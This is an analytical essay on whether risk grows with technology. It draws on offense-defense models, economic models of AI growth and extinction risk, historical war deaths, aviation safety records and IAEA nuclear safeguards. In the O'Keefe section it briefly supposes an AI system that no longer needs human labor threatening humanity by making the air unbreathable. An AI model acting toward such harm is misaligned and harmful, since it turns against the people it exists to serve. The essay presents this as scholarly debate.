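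More defense is still worthwhile in this case. Firing four interceptors instead of two at each of the 100 missiles cuts the expected hits from 4 to 0.16. But the defender has to add interceptors faster than the attacker adds missiles, whereas in the software model keeping up is eventually enough.

Defensive drones might be able to saturate the air around a target, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

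### When easier attacks do less harm

Scholars disagree about whether easier attacks make the world more dangerous, so Garfinkel and Dafoe take no position on it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe study this question with a model of war between two identical states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They find that the states' welfare is highest when defense has a strong advantage, falls to its lowest point as attacking becomes easier, and then partly recovers as offense gains a strong advantage.

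When defense is strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack. As offense gets stronger, each state has to spend more on arms to keep the peace, and eventually peace breaks down. States at war spend the most when neither attacking nor defending has a built-in advantage, because arms then make the most difference to who wins. These wars are long and destructive. If offense gets stronger still, being the attacker matters more than having a larger army. States then spend less on arms, and wars become shorter and more decisive, leaving the winner with no rival to arm against.

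Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with the unification of China in 221 BC. After some 250 years of war between rival states, better siege technology and military organization helped one ruler conquer the rest in nine years. They caution, however, that governments have often overestimated the power of offense. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, for example, was meant to be quick but became a war of attrition. The result also depends on wars being short and leaving a winner who benefits from the peace, so it gives little reason to expect lower risk from weapons that could devastate both sides, or from attackers who don't want to govern anyone.

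### Growth at a constant risk

Economists have studied a different trade-off, between growth and the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilization. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption at a rate g per year but carries a constant yearly risk δ of killing everyone. After T years of use, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society should keep using the AI until

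v(c) = g/δ

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6.

Jones assumes for illustration that g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, which makes g/δ equal to 10. Society should then use the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10 years of consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5 and society should not start at all. Jones describes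 these values of δ as made up, so the results show how much the answer depends on the assumptions but don't establish how long society should use the AI.

Health benefits can also change how much risk is worth accepting. In another version of the model, adopting AI carries a single immediate risk of extinction. With γ at 2, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in exchange for 10 percent yearly growth, and up to 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit with 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent.

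In Jones's main model, the yearly risk never declines with experience or spending, so the only way to limit the total risk is to stop. He acknowledges that safety research might lower the yearly risk, and that it may be best to wait until it has.

### Growth that pays for safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society can give up consumption for safety. Their formula is δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, where x is the share of potential consumption that society keeps. A planner chooses x by weighing consumption against survival at each moment.

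While people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable and the future they would lose is worth less. The planner gives up nothing for safety, so risk rises by α percent for each percent of technological growth. Once people are rich enough, extra consumption matters less to them than staying alive, and the planner begins to lower x. In the long run, the elasticity of risk with respect to technology approaches

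−(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

where γ has the same meaning as in Jones's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5. Each percent of technological growth at first raises risk by 1 percent. In the long run, it comes with a 0.6 percent cut in x, so that consumption grows 0.4 percent and risk falls 0.2 percent. They call the resulting inverted U an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

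In their simulation, technology grows 2 percent a year. The annual risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 percent today, peaks at just under 0.2 percent in roughly 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Of the 35 percent chance of catastrophe, only about 3.5 percentage points come in the 25 years before the peak. The rest comes afterward because the risk falls slowly. At its long-run rate of decline, 0.4 percent a year, it takes about 170 years to halve.

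Long-term survival is possible in the model only under two conditions. First, β must be larger than α. Otherwise society can avoid eventual catastrophe only by letting consumption fall toward zero. Second, γ must be greater than 1. If it is less than 1, people continue to value extra consumption so much that yearly risk levels off above zero, which makes eventual catastrophe certain. If γ is exactly 1, risk keeps falling, but too slowly to prevent catastrophe, because the yearly risks add up without limit.

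The result also depends on good policy, because faster growth is safe only if safety efforts respond to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which risk equals technology, A, times x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero.

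### Whether faster growth is safer

If the danger comes from having a technology, a society that stopped developing would face the same yearly risk forever. Faster growth would get it past the dangerous period sooner. In the simulation, a sudden jump of ten years' progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

The danger might instead come from developing new technologies, as with Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by adding a factor to the formula, the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. If safety policy is fixed, faster progress lowers total risk when ζ is below 1, makes no difference when it equals 1, and raises total risk when it is above 1, in which case stopping completely is safest. But in a 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically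 above zero.

In the first version of the argument, which Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020, consumption raised risk and the production of safety goods lowered it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, an online critique, described the formula as a vast simplification and the conclusions as "not very robust". The philosopher David Thorstad objected, according to an online summary of his paper, that the most worrying risks probably come from technology rather than consumption. The newer formula addresses this objection by letting technology raise risk directly.

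Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company and its regulators when nobody knows how well safety efforts work. The company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. Regulators want to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying development by more than a year. Without protection, the final AI model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research must halve the risk nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 months even if all computing power went to safety. Development may last at most 30 months, so regulators cannot meet both goals if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed. The inputs are forecasters' judgments rather than measurements.

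### What the models leave out

The growth models assume that one planner acts for everyone. In practice, governments and companies decide separately, and they pay for safety that benefits others. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh argued in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that markets and governments are therefore likely to spend too little on preventing extinction. The models also treat technology as a single quantity, although society might speed up vaccines while slowing dangerous research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that such a selective approach could reduce risk more than changing the overall pace.

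Garfinkel and Dafoe model a single round of conflict, in which both sides make all their investments at once. They suspect that several rounds would not usually change the pattern, but have not studied this in depth. A disaster in an early round could end the process before defenses reach saturation. Suppose that attackers and defenders of software with 10 flaws go through five rounds, starting afresh each time, with equal efforts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The expected numbers of unknown flaws are 1.6, 2.4, 2.4, 1.6 and 0, or 8 in total. If each unknown flaw has a 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of a disaster before the final, safe round is about one in three. If both sides could skip from an effort of 4 directly to 10, the chance would be just under one in five.

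## What the long record of wars and accidents shows

In the models of attack and defense, risk follows from assumptions about flaws, weapons and budgets, and history provides a rougher test. Scholars have estimated war deaths over six centuries in which weapons changed radically, and researchers have tracked deaths in commercial aviation since the late 1960s, while traffic grew enormously.

### The case that harm has not followed capability

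In the essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that even technological revolutions have barely altered the balance between attackers and defenders. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per capita worldwide from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. Tabarrok adds that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

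Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers must also defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore also exposes the people who use it, and may leave the balance of power much as it was. This seems plausible for rival states, which have similar things to lose, but less so for a terrorist who expects to die in the attack.

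The computing figures are weaker evidence than they look because computing has become so much cheaper. If losses to hackers had risen a thousandfold while computing became ten million times cheaper, the risk elasticity would be ln(1,000) / ln(10,000,000), or only about 0.43. That would count as relative decoupling, but few people would find a thousandfold rise in losses reassuring.

### What war deaths measure

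*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (O'Keefe, 2024) makes four objections. The most basic is that war deaths do not measure the offense-defense balance. The balance describes a pair of opponents and the territory they contest, whereas the death rate describes the whole world. Easier attacks may lead to more wars, but strong defenses can make each war longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. The same death rate could therefore occur whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

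O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, since easier conquest should leave fewer and larger states. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land. He is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. The increase may reflect a long-run advantage for attackers, but better transport and administration also help governments rule large areas, so territory is an imperfect measure too.

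The death rate may instead reflect how much loss people will bear before they stop fighting, which would explain why it stays within a range whatever the weapons. Such a limit would give little protection in a war that killed most of its victims before anyone could surrender.

O'Keefe also objects that a temporary advantage can be enough to conquer or destroy a neighbor. Many states have done so, and their victims gained nothing if the balance later recovered. A short-lived advantage even gives its holder a reason to attack quickly. Against Tabarrok's explanation, he objects that an AI system that no longer needed human labor could threaten humanity but not itself by making the air unbreathable, so it would not have to invent a defense against its own weapon.

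Finally, O'Keefe observes that the worst wars have become deadlier. On Tabarrok's graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several have since. A flat average can hide this kind of tail risk. One reader replied that wars have become more widespread rather than more destructive for those involved. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population but barely affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

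If the reader is right, tail risk has still risen, because a war that reaches everywhere leaves no untouched region from which recovery could begin. Cirillo and Taleb similarly argue that a Roman war could not have spread to the Americas, but a war in the Middle East could now become a world war.

The rise in the worst death tolls also depends on starting the record in 1400. Cirillo and Taleb's data go back to the first century and include China's Three Kingdoms wars, which by their estimate killed 38 million people, or 19 percent of humanity. The Second World War killed about 73 million, or 3 percent. But the Chinese wars lasted for decades, and ancient death tolls are unreliable. Scholars long estimated deaths in the An Lushan rebellion of 755 from tax censuses, whose totals may have fallen partly because fewer officials were left to count people.

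### How a flat line can mislead

Tabarrok's graph uses a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold rise takes up the same height. According to Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked*, deaths per 100,000 people were about 2 in 1400, 150 during the Thirty Years' War, 90 in the First World War, 200 in the Second and 2 in 2000. The rate was about the same in 2000 as in 1400, but it had risen a hundredfold by the Second World War. O'Keefe agrees that the scale hides these swings but still finds the lack of a long-run trend interesting.

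The same death rate meant about 15 times as many deaths in 2000 as in 1400, because the world had roughly 15 times as many people.

The underlying data are also incomplete. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) explains that they come from a catalog by the political scientist Peter Brecke, who called it unfinished. The catalog covers conflicts with at least 32 deaths in a year and tries to include deaths from disease and starvation. Coverage is worst for the distant past and for places outside Europe. Where Brecke found no death toll, Our World in Data entered the minimum of 32. These gaps probably make the early centuries look too peaceful, which would hide a decline and so strengthen Tabarrok's case. But the estimates for known wars could be too high or too low.

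Another problem is that people mostly build what they can defend. Suppose companies put a service online only if they expect hackers to take less than 1 percent of its value. Losses then stay below 1 percent whether hacking is easy or hard, and only the number of services changes. Modern encryption, for example, made it possible to move much more commerce online. The loss rate can therefore stay stable despite a large shift toward defenders, or despite a shift toward attackers that keeps companies from launching valuable services.

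Stability may also be expensive. Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold in total. He considers this normal because the economy grew and a larger share of it moved online. Even so, the record shows only that the risk remaining after a great deal of defensive work stayed manageable.

The record also has a survivorship bias, because people can only look back on histories that someone survived. If the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone were 1 percent, humanity would have a 45 percent chance of avoiding such a war for 80 years, compared with 99 percent if the yearly chance were 0.01 percent. In either case, historians alive after 80 years would report that no such war had happened. But this bias applies only to disasters that leave almost no one to record them, so it cannot explain why historians know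 of no war that killed half of humanity.

### Whether large wars are becoming rarer

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that wars between great powers, and between developed states generally, have almost disappeared since 1945. After Taleb called this "long peace" a statistical illusion, Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that he had evidence beyond the low number of wars. He said conquest had become rare, conscription had declined, and developed countries were spending a smaller share of their economies on the military.

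Pinker accepts that great-power wars became steadily more destructive from 1500 to 1945, and that war may now be less likely while the worst possible war has become worse. He considers it meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall. The question is meaningful, but nobody can answer it in practice because there is no reliable probability for the worst war.

Cirillo and Taleb tested the idea of a long peace against 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts with at least 10 million deaths were on average 133 years apart. If such conflicts arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in 60 years is about 64 percent, so 60 years without one is weak evidence of change. An online critique, *No peace in our time?*, objects that this ignores population growth, because more people should mean more large wars at the same level of violence. When Cirillo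 and Taleb scale every death toll to the present world population, the average gap falls to 52 years, and the chance of 60 years without such a conflict falls to about 32 percent. The objection weakens their argument considerably, but chance could still explain the absence of such conflicts.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses a more uniform dataset of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset defined large wars as those in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625 each. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, about one every six years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, about one every 13 years. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the historical starting dates and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the full list. About 62 percent of these simulated histories contained a period at least as peaceful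 as the one after 1940. At the postwar pace, the long peace would have to last about another 100 years before chance became an unlikely explanation.

With so few wars to study, Clauset's test could miss a real improvement, though probably not a dramatic one, so he does not conclude that nothing changed. If the risk has stayed constant, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 percent per century. The magazine Nautilus reports that his median estimate of the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, with a 5 percent chance that it comes in under 400. These forecasts assume that the pattern of past wars extends to wars larger than any so far.

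Clauset's result is puzzling because population, trade and weapons all changed enormously over the period. It also differs from Tabarrok's. Clauset finds no clear change in the absolute size of wars, while Tabarrok finds a constant death rate, which would mean larger wars as population grew. The two results need not contradict each other, because they cover different periods and kinds of conflict.

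Other tests find a change around 1950. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also analyzed 95 interstate wars from the project that supplied Clauset's data. They looked for the point where the whole distribution of battle deaths shifted, rather than counting only the largest wars, and found that 1950 was the most likely one.

*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, argues that this dataset is misleading. For the 19th and early 20th centuries, it includes only wars between powers that Britain or France recognized as states, so it omits many colonial wars and makes the 19th century look more peaceful than it was. The paper instead uses a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including civil wars such as the American one. Had wars kept starting at the pre-1951 rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011. Only 49 did,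 and the probability of so few at the earlier rate is below one in 10,000.

The evidence of a decline is weaker for larger wars. The median war in the whole period killed 4,178 soldiers. Of the wars that killed more, about 40 would have been expected to begin after 1950 had there been no decline, and 28 did. The probability of so few by chance is slightly above 3 percent. There are too few of the very largest wars to tell whether they declined. Even for wars above the median, the method has less than an even chance of detecting a 30 percent decline. The case for a decline becomes stronger when Spagat and colleagues adjust for world population.

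Better medicine may explain part of any decline in war deaths, because army doctors now save soldiers who would once have died. Spagat and colleagues accept this but see it as a partial explanation of the decline, not an objection to it. They are right if the aim is to measure residual risk, since saving the wounded does reduce harm. But the count of deaths is a misleading measure of whether people have become less willing to fight.

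Conventional wars have probably become less frequent, but it is unclear whether the largest ones, which cause most of the deaths, have too. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945 but that war in general has not necessarily declined.

Recent years have made the optimistic view harder to hold. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the latest summary from its conflict data program, lists 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, eight of them between states. Both figures are the highest since records began in 1946. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, or roughly 3 per 100,000. That rate is far below those of the world wars, but 2025 was still one of the deadliest years since the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

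### Safer flights and many more of them

Commercial aviation has a much clearer record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra analyzed deaths per passenger boarding worldwide, as reported in MIT News' *Study*. The risk fell 39-fold, from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving every decade.

More recent figures are similar. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reported in *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026) that nearly 5 billion passengers flew in 2025. It counted 387 deaths that year, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*. That is about one death per 13 million boardings.

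The natural measure of capability for this risk elasticity is the number of boardings. If there were about 400 million a year in the early 1970s, traffic had grown 12.5-fold by 2025. The death rate per boarding fell by a factor of about 37 over the same period, so its elasticity is −ln(37) / ln(12.5), or about −1.4. Total deaths equal boardings times the death rate, so their elasticity is 1 higher, or about −0.4. The table shows how the results change with the assumed starting traffic.

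| Boardings a year, early 1970s | Growth by 2025 | Elasticity of deaths per boarding | Elasticity of total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 20-fold | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 400 million | 12.5-fold | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| 625 million | 8-fold | −1.7 | −0.7 |

Total deaths would have risen only if traffic had grown more than 37-fold. This is absolute decoupling because total deaths did not rise, which is a stricter test than a fall in harm per user.

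The elasticity's sign is more certain than its size, because a few crashes account for most of each year's deaths. ICAO (2025) recorded 72 deaths in 2023 and 296 in 2024. In 2025 the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60 percent, but deaths still rose because one crash killed 260 people. Without that crash, the middle elasticity of total deaths would be about −0.9 instead of −0.4. Rates over several years are steadier. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025 (AviationPros, *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*).

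Barnett credits several measures, including aircraft collision avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. His study documents the trend but does not measure how much each contributed. Differences between countries suggest that safety depends on more than the technology. In 2018–2022, the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the group of countries with the worst records as in the group with the best. Airlines everywhere fly broadly similar planes, so maintenance, training and oversight probably explain much of the gap, though older fleets and poorer airports may contribute too.

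Deaths per boarding also leave out some of the harm that aviation makes possible. Most victims of the September 11 attacks were on the ground. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that from March 2020 to December 2022, about 4,760 people died of Covid-19 because of transmission on planes, about 12 times the number of deaths ICAO counted in 2025. In their separate estimate for the United States, most of the victims had not been passengers. Flying has become much safer for passengers, but deaths per boarding don't show whether air travel has become less dangerous to everyone else.

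### Why accidents teach faster than attacks

Aviation became safer partly because most of its dangers do not adapt to defenses. When a metal part cracks from fatigue and engineers strengthen it, there is no adversary to look for another way to bring down the plane. If ten independent faults each cause ten deaths a year, repairing one saves ten lives a year, and repairing all ten saves 100.

An attacker whose best method is blocked can switch to another. Suppose an attacker has ten methods, the deadliest of which would kill 100 people and the second deadliest 95. Blocking the deadliest saves only five lives, whereas it would save all 100 if the attacker had no other workable method. Early progress against an attacker with many methods may therefore barely show in the statistics.

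Accidents also provide more evidence than attacks do. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. Investigators could learn from the other 43 without anyone having died. Attacks are rarer, and plotters hide their failures. Investigators can usually publish the cause of a crash so that every airline can fix it, but publishing how an attack worked may help the next attacker.

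Security measures can also create new vulnerabilities. After September 11, airlines installed reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain, then crashed the plane, killing all 150 people aboard.

The difference is one of degree. Barnett's death rates include deliberate attacks and have still improved overall. Learning from accidents also depends on someone finishing the investigation. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes IATA's concern that late investigations are holding back further improvements.

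Governments can learn from wars too. Spagat and colleagues argue that the superpowers learned from the Korean War how dangerous it was to try to overturn the existing division of the world by force. North Korea failed to take the South, the United Nations forces then failed to take the North, and the two sides settled for containing each other. The rivals fought later wars with more restraint, but they learned that restraint from a conflict that came close to nuclear war.

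## Nuclear technology: guarding the material a bomb needs

Since the 1950s, governments have tried to let nuclear power spread while keeping nuclear weapons rare. They can try because every nuclear weapon needs a material that is scarce, hard to make and measurable. This makes nuclear technology the clearest test of whether guarding an essential material can limit risk while a technology spreads.

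### A scarce material

Friess, Kütt and colleagues note that all nuclear weapons, from the first fission bombs to modern thermonuclear weapons, need fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The usual choices are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium. Enrichment produces HEU by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

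Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235. Power reactors typically use fuel with a few percent, uranium above 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and weapons grade is about 90 percent. Reactor fuel is closer to weapons grade than these percentages suggest. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235, and enrichment consists of removing the others. Ignoring losses, a plant must remove about 844 atoms to reach 4.5 percent, another 144 to reach 60 percent, and only 4 more to reach 90 percent. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon and can do the rest with the same machines.

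A weapons program also needs far less enrichment capacity than a power industry. In the tables published with Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), France's commercial plant has roughly 470 to 940 times the capacity of North Korea's known plant at Yongbyon.

Few states can make fissile material. In a chapter of *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, edited by Harris (2016), the nuclear policy scholar James Acton reports that 71 states held significant amounts of nuclear material, but only 15 ran enrichment or reprocessing plants. Developing enrichment costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs. Experts disagree about whether terrorists could build a bomb from material they had acquired, but most agree that terrorists could not make the material themselves. Securing existing stocks would therefore keep terrorists from getting the material for a bomb,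 even if they were able to build one.

### How safeguards work

States want the material too, and many have a legitimate use for it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, a system of checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They tolerate this intrusion partly because, as Vaynman and Volpe argued, nuclear technology has few uses outside its own industry.

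Safeguards begin with a declaration. Each state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how much enters and leaves each facility. Inspectors then check the books much as an auditor would:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors can check whether nuclear material is missing because the total amount of uranium and plutonium changes only in a reactor, where physicists can calculate the change. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb, as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 8 kg of plutonium. Some experts think a first bomb could need less.

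Measurement error limits what accounting can detect. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and its yearly balance has a standard error of 0.5 percent of that, or 40 kg. If inspectors accept one false alarm in 20 years, they must ignore discrepancies below about 66 kg. The theft of 8 kg over the year would raise the alarm only about 7 percent of the time. The chance of detection would reach 95 percent only if a thief took about 130 kg.

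Seals and cameras help to fill this gap. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera over a storage pool shows whether anyone has moved the fuel, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again. Inspectors also count items, take samples and compare the results with the state's reports. For HEU, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran. The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 such checks in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

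If material seems to be missing, inspectors measure again and ask for an explanation. If a state cannot or will not give one, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can declare the state in noncompliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. The treaty sets no penalty. Acton repeats a common comparison of safeguards to a burglar alarm rather than a door lock, because inspectors can expose cheating but cannot stop it.

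Detection deters cheating only if punishment is likely to follow. Suppose a cheating state has a 90 percent chance of being detected and, if detected, a 20 percent chance of being seriously punished. Its overall chance of serious punishment is 18 percent. Perfect detection would raise that to only 20 percent, while doubling the chance of punishment after detection would raise it to 36 percent.

### The record since the 1960s

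In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than 60 years later, nine do: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kennedy was describing what might happen if prevention failed, so his figures are closer to an estimate of inherent risk than to a failed forecast.

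Nuclear plants generated more than 30 times as much electricity in 2024 as in 1970, while the number of nuclear-armed states rose from six, counting Israel, to nine. The elasticity is ln(9/6) / ln(30), or about 0.12. That is relative decoupling by a wide margin, but the elasticity measures the spread of weapons rather than risk, because one new nuclear state may be far more dangerous than another.

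Governments have also removed material from places that did not need it. In the early decades of nuclear power, the United States and the Soviet Union exported research reactors that ran on HEU. Since 1978 an American-led program has helped operators switch to low-enriched fuel, which cannot be used directly in a bomb, and more than 100 reactors and isotope plants have converted or closed. Conversion is more durable than guarding because the HEU is no longer there to steal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, counted 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2023, down from more than 50 in the early 1990s.

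The remaining holdings vary widely. Australia had 2.7 kg of civilian HEU in 2019, at most about a tenth of a significant quantity. Germany reported 420 kg in research reactors for 2024, according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that there are about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium worldwide.

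### Where inspection failed

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program using centrifuge parts from Western companies. They had been checking only the material Iraq declared, and Iraq had not declared all of it. Acton suggests that the negotiators who wrote the rules had assumed nobody could hide a program that large.

In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires states to declare more and lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice. Where the protocol is in force, the agency tries to establish both that no declared material is missing and that the country has no hidden material. It had reached this conclusion for 65 states in 2014 and, according to the EU, for 75 by 2025, when it was still evaluating 63 more. But joining is voluntary, and small centrifuge plants are still very hard to find.

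Better technology could make secret enrichment plants harder to find. GE Hitachi, which planned a laser enrichment plant in the United States, advertised that it would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. A secret copy would have the same advantages. American regulators licensed the plant in 2012 essentially without considering this risk. According to Acton, the company was the only body with detailed knowledge of the process that tried to assess the danger. Its assessment reportedly ran to seven pages, including three pages of author biographies.

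IAEA safeguards gave warning of North Korea's weapons program in 1994, when the agency's board found the country in noncompliance, 12 years before its first nuclear test. The warning helped delay the program, because an agreement that year froze plutonium production until 2002, but other governments never found a threat or an offer that ended it. North Korea also acquired centrifuge technology that had leaked from Urenco, a European enrichment company, which gave it a second route to a bomb. Safeguards failed to give early warning in Syria, where the IAEA began investigating a secret reactor only after Israel had bombed it in 2007.

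Iran's case is the hardest to interpret. By late 2003, inspectors had enough evidence for a finding of noncompliance, but the board waited until 2005 to make one, partly because it feared giving the United States a justification for war. A 2015 agreement limited how much uranium Iran could enrich, and to what level. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later went well beyond those limits. Ordinary safeguards did not forbid this, because they require a state to declare its material but set no ceiling on enrichment.

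By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). The IAEA could give such a precise figure because it still had access to all of Iran's declared sites. It had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons program. Israel and the United States, arguing that Iran was too close to a bomb, then destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants. Inspectors had planned to visit a fourth plant, at Isfahan, on the day the bombing began.

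IAEA inspectors still have not seen the Iranian enrichment plant. The agency knows neither its exact location nor whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites later in 2025, but a second war began in February 2026 and brought new strikes on nuclear facilities. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. By then the IAEA had not verified Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium for 17 months, although its goal is to do so every month.

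The strikes greatly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but they also ended the inspections that tracked the uranium it had already enriched. Whether the residual risk fell depends on where that uranium is now, and the IAEA cannot say. A small plant would be enough to enrich it to weapons grade.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

Acton finds it hard to deny that safeguards played an important part in keeping nuclear weapons rarer than nuclear technology. That seems right, but other causes were at work in the same decades, and we would expect each of them to slow the spread of weapons too.

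Scarcity of material cannot explain every case. The tables of enrichment plants published with Kristensen and Korda's chapter include six countries without nuclear weapons: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. Japan is the most striking case, as a comparison of plutonium stocks shows.

| | Separated plutonium (kg) | Significant quantities | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
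| Japan (stored at home) | 8,600 | 1,075 | No |
| Israel | 900 | about 110 | Yes |
| Pakistan | 620 | about 78 | Yes |
| North Korea | 40 | 5 | Yes |

Japan's plutonium comes from power reactors. Specialists have argued about how suitable such material is for weapons, but the IAEA treats nearly all plutonium as usable. Japan also keeps another 35.8 tonnes in France and Britain, so something other than a shortage of plutonium must be keeping it from building a bomb.

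Alliances may be one reason some countries renounced the bomb. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are under American protection, and Acton credits both superpowers with "strong-arming recalcitrant allies" into giving up nuclear weapons. But Argentina and Brazil, which had no comparable nuclear guarantee, abandoned their military programs around 1990, as civilian governments replaced generals and the rivalry between the two countries eased. South Africa went further and dismantled the bombs it had built. In all three countries, the main change was that leaders no longer wanted the weapons.

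Cost probably mattered more for poorer countries, though North Korea and Pakistan show that a determined government can bear it. Controlling bomb material matters most when a government badly wants a bomb but has weak industry, as in Iraq, which needed foreign parts that exporters could have refused to sell.

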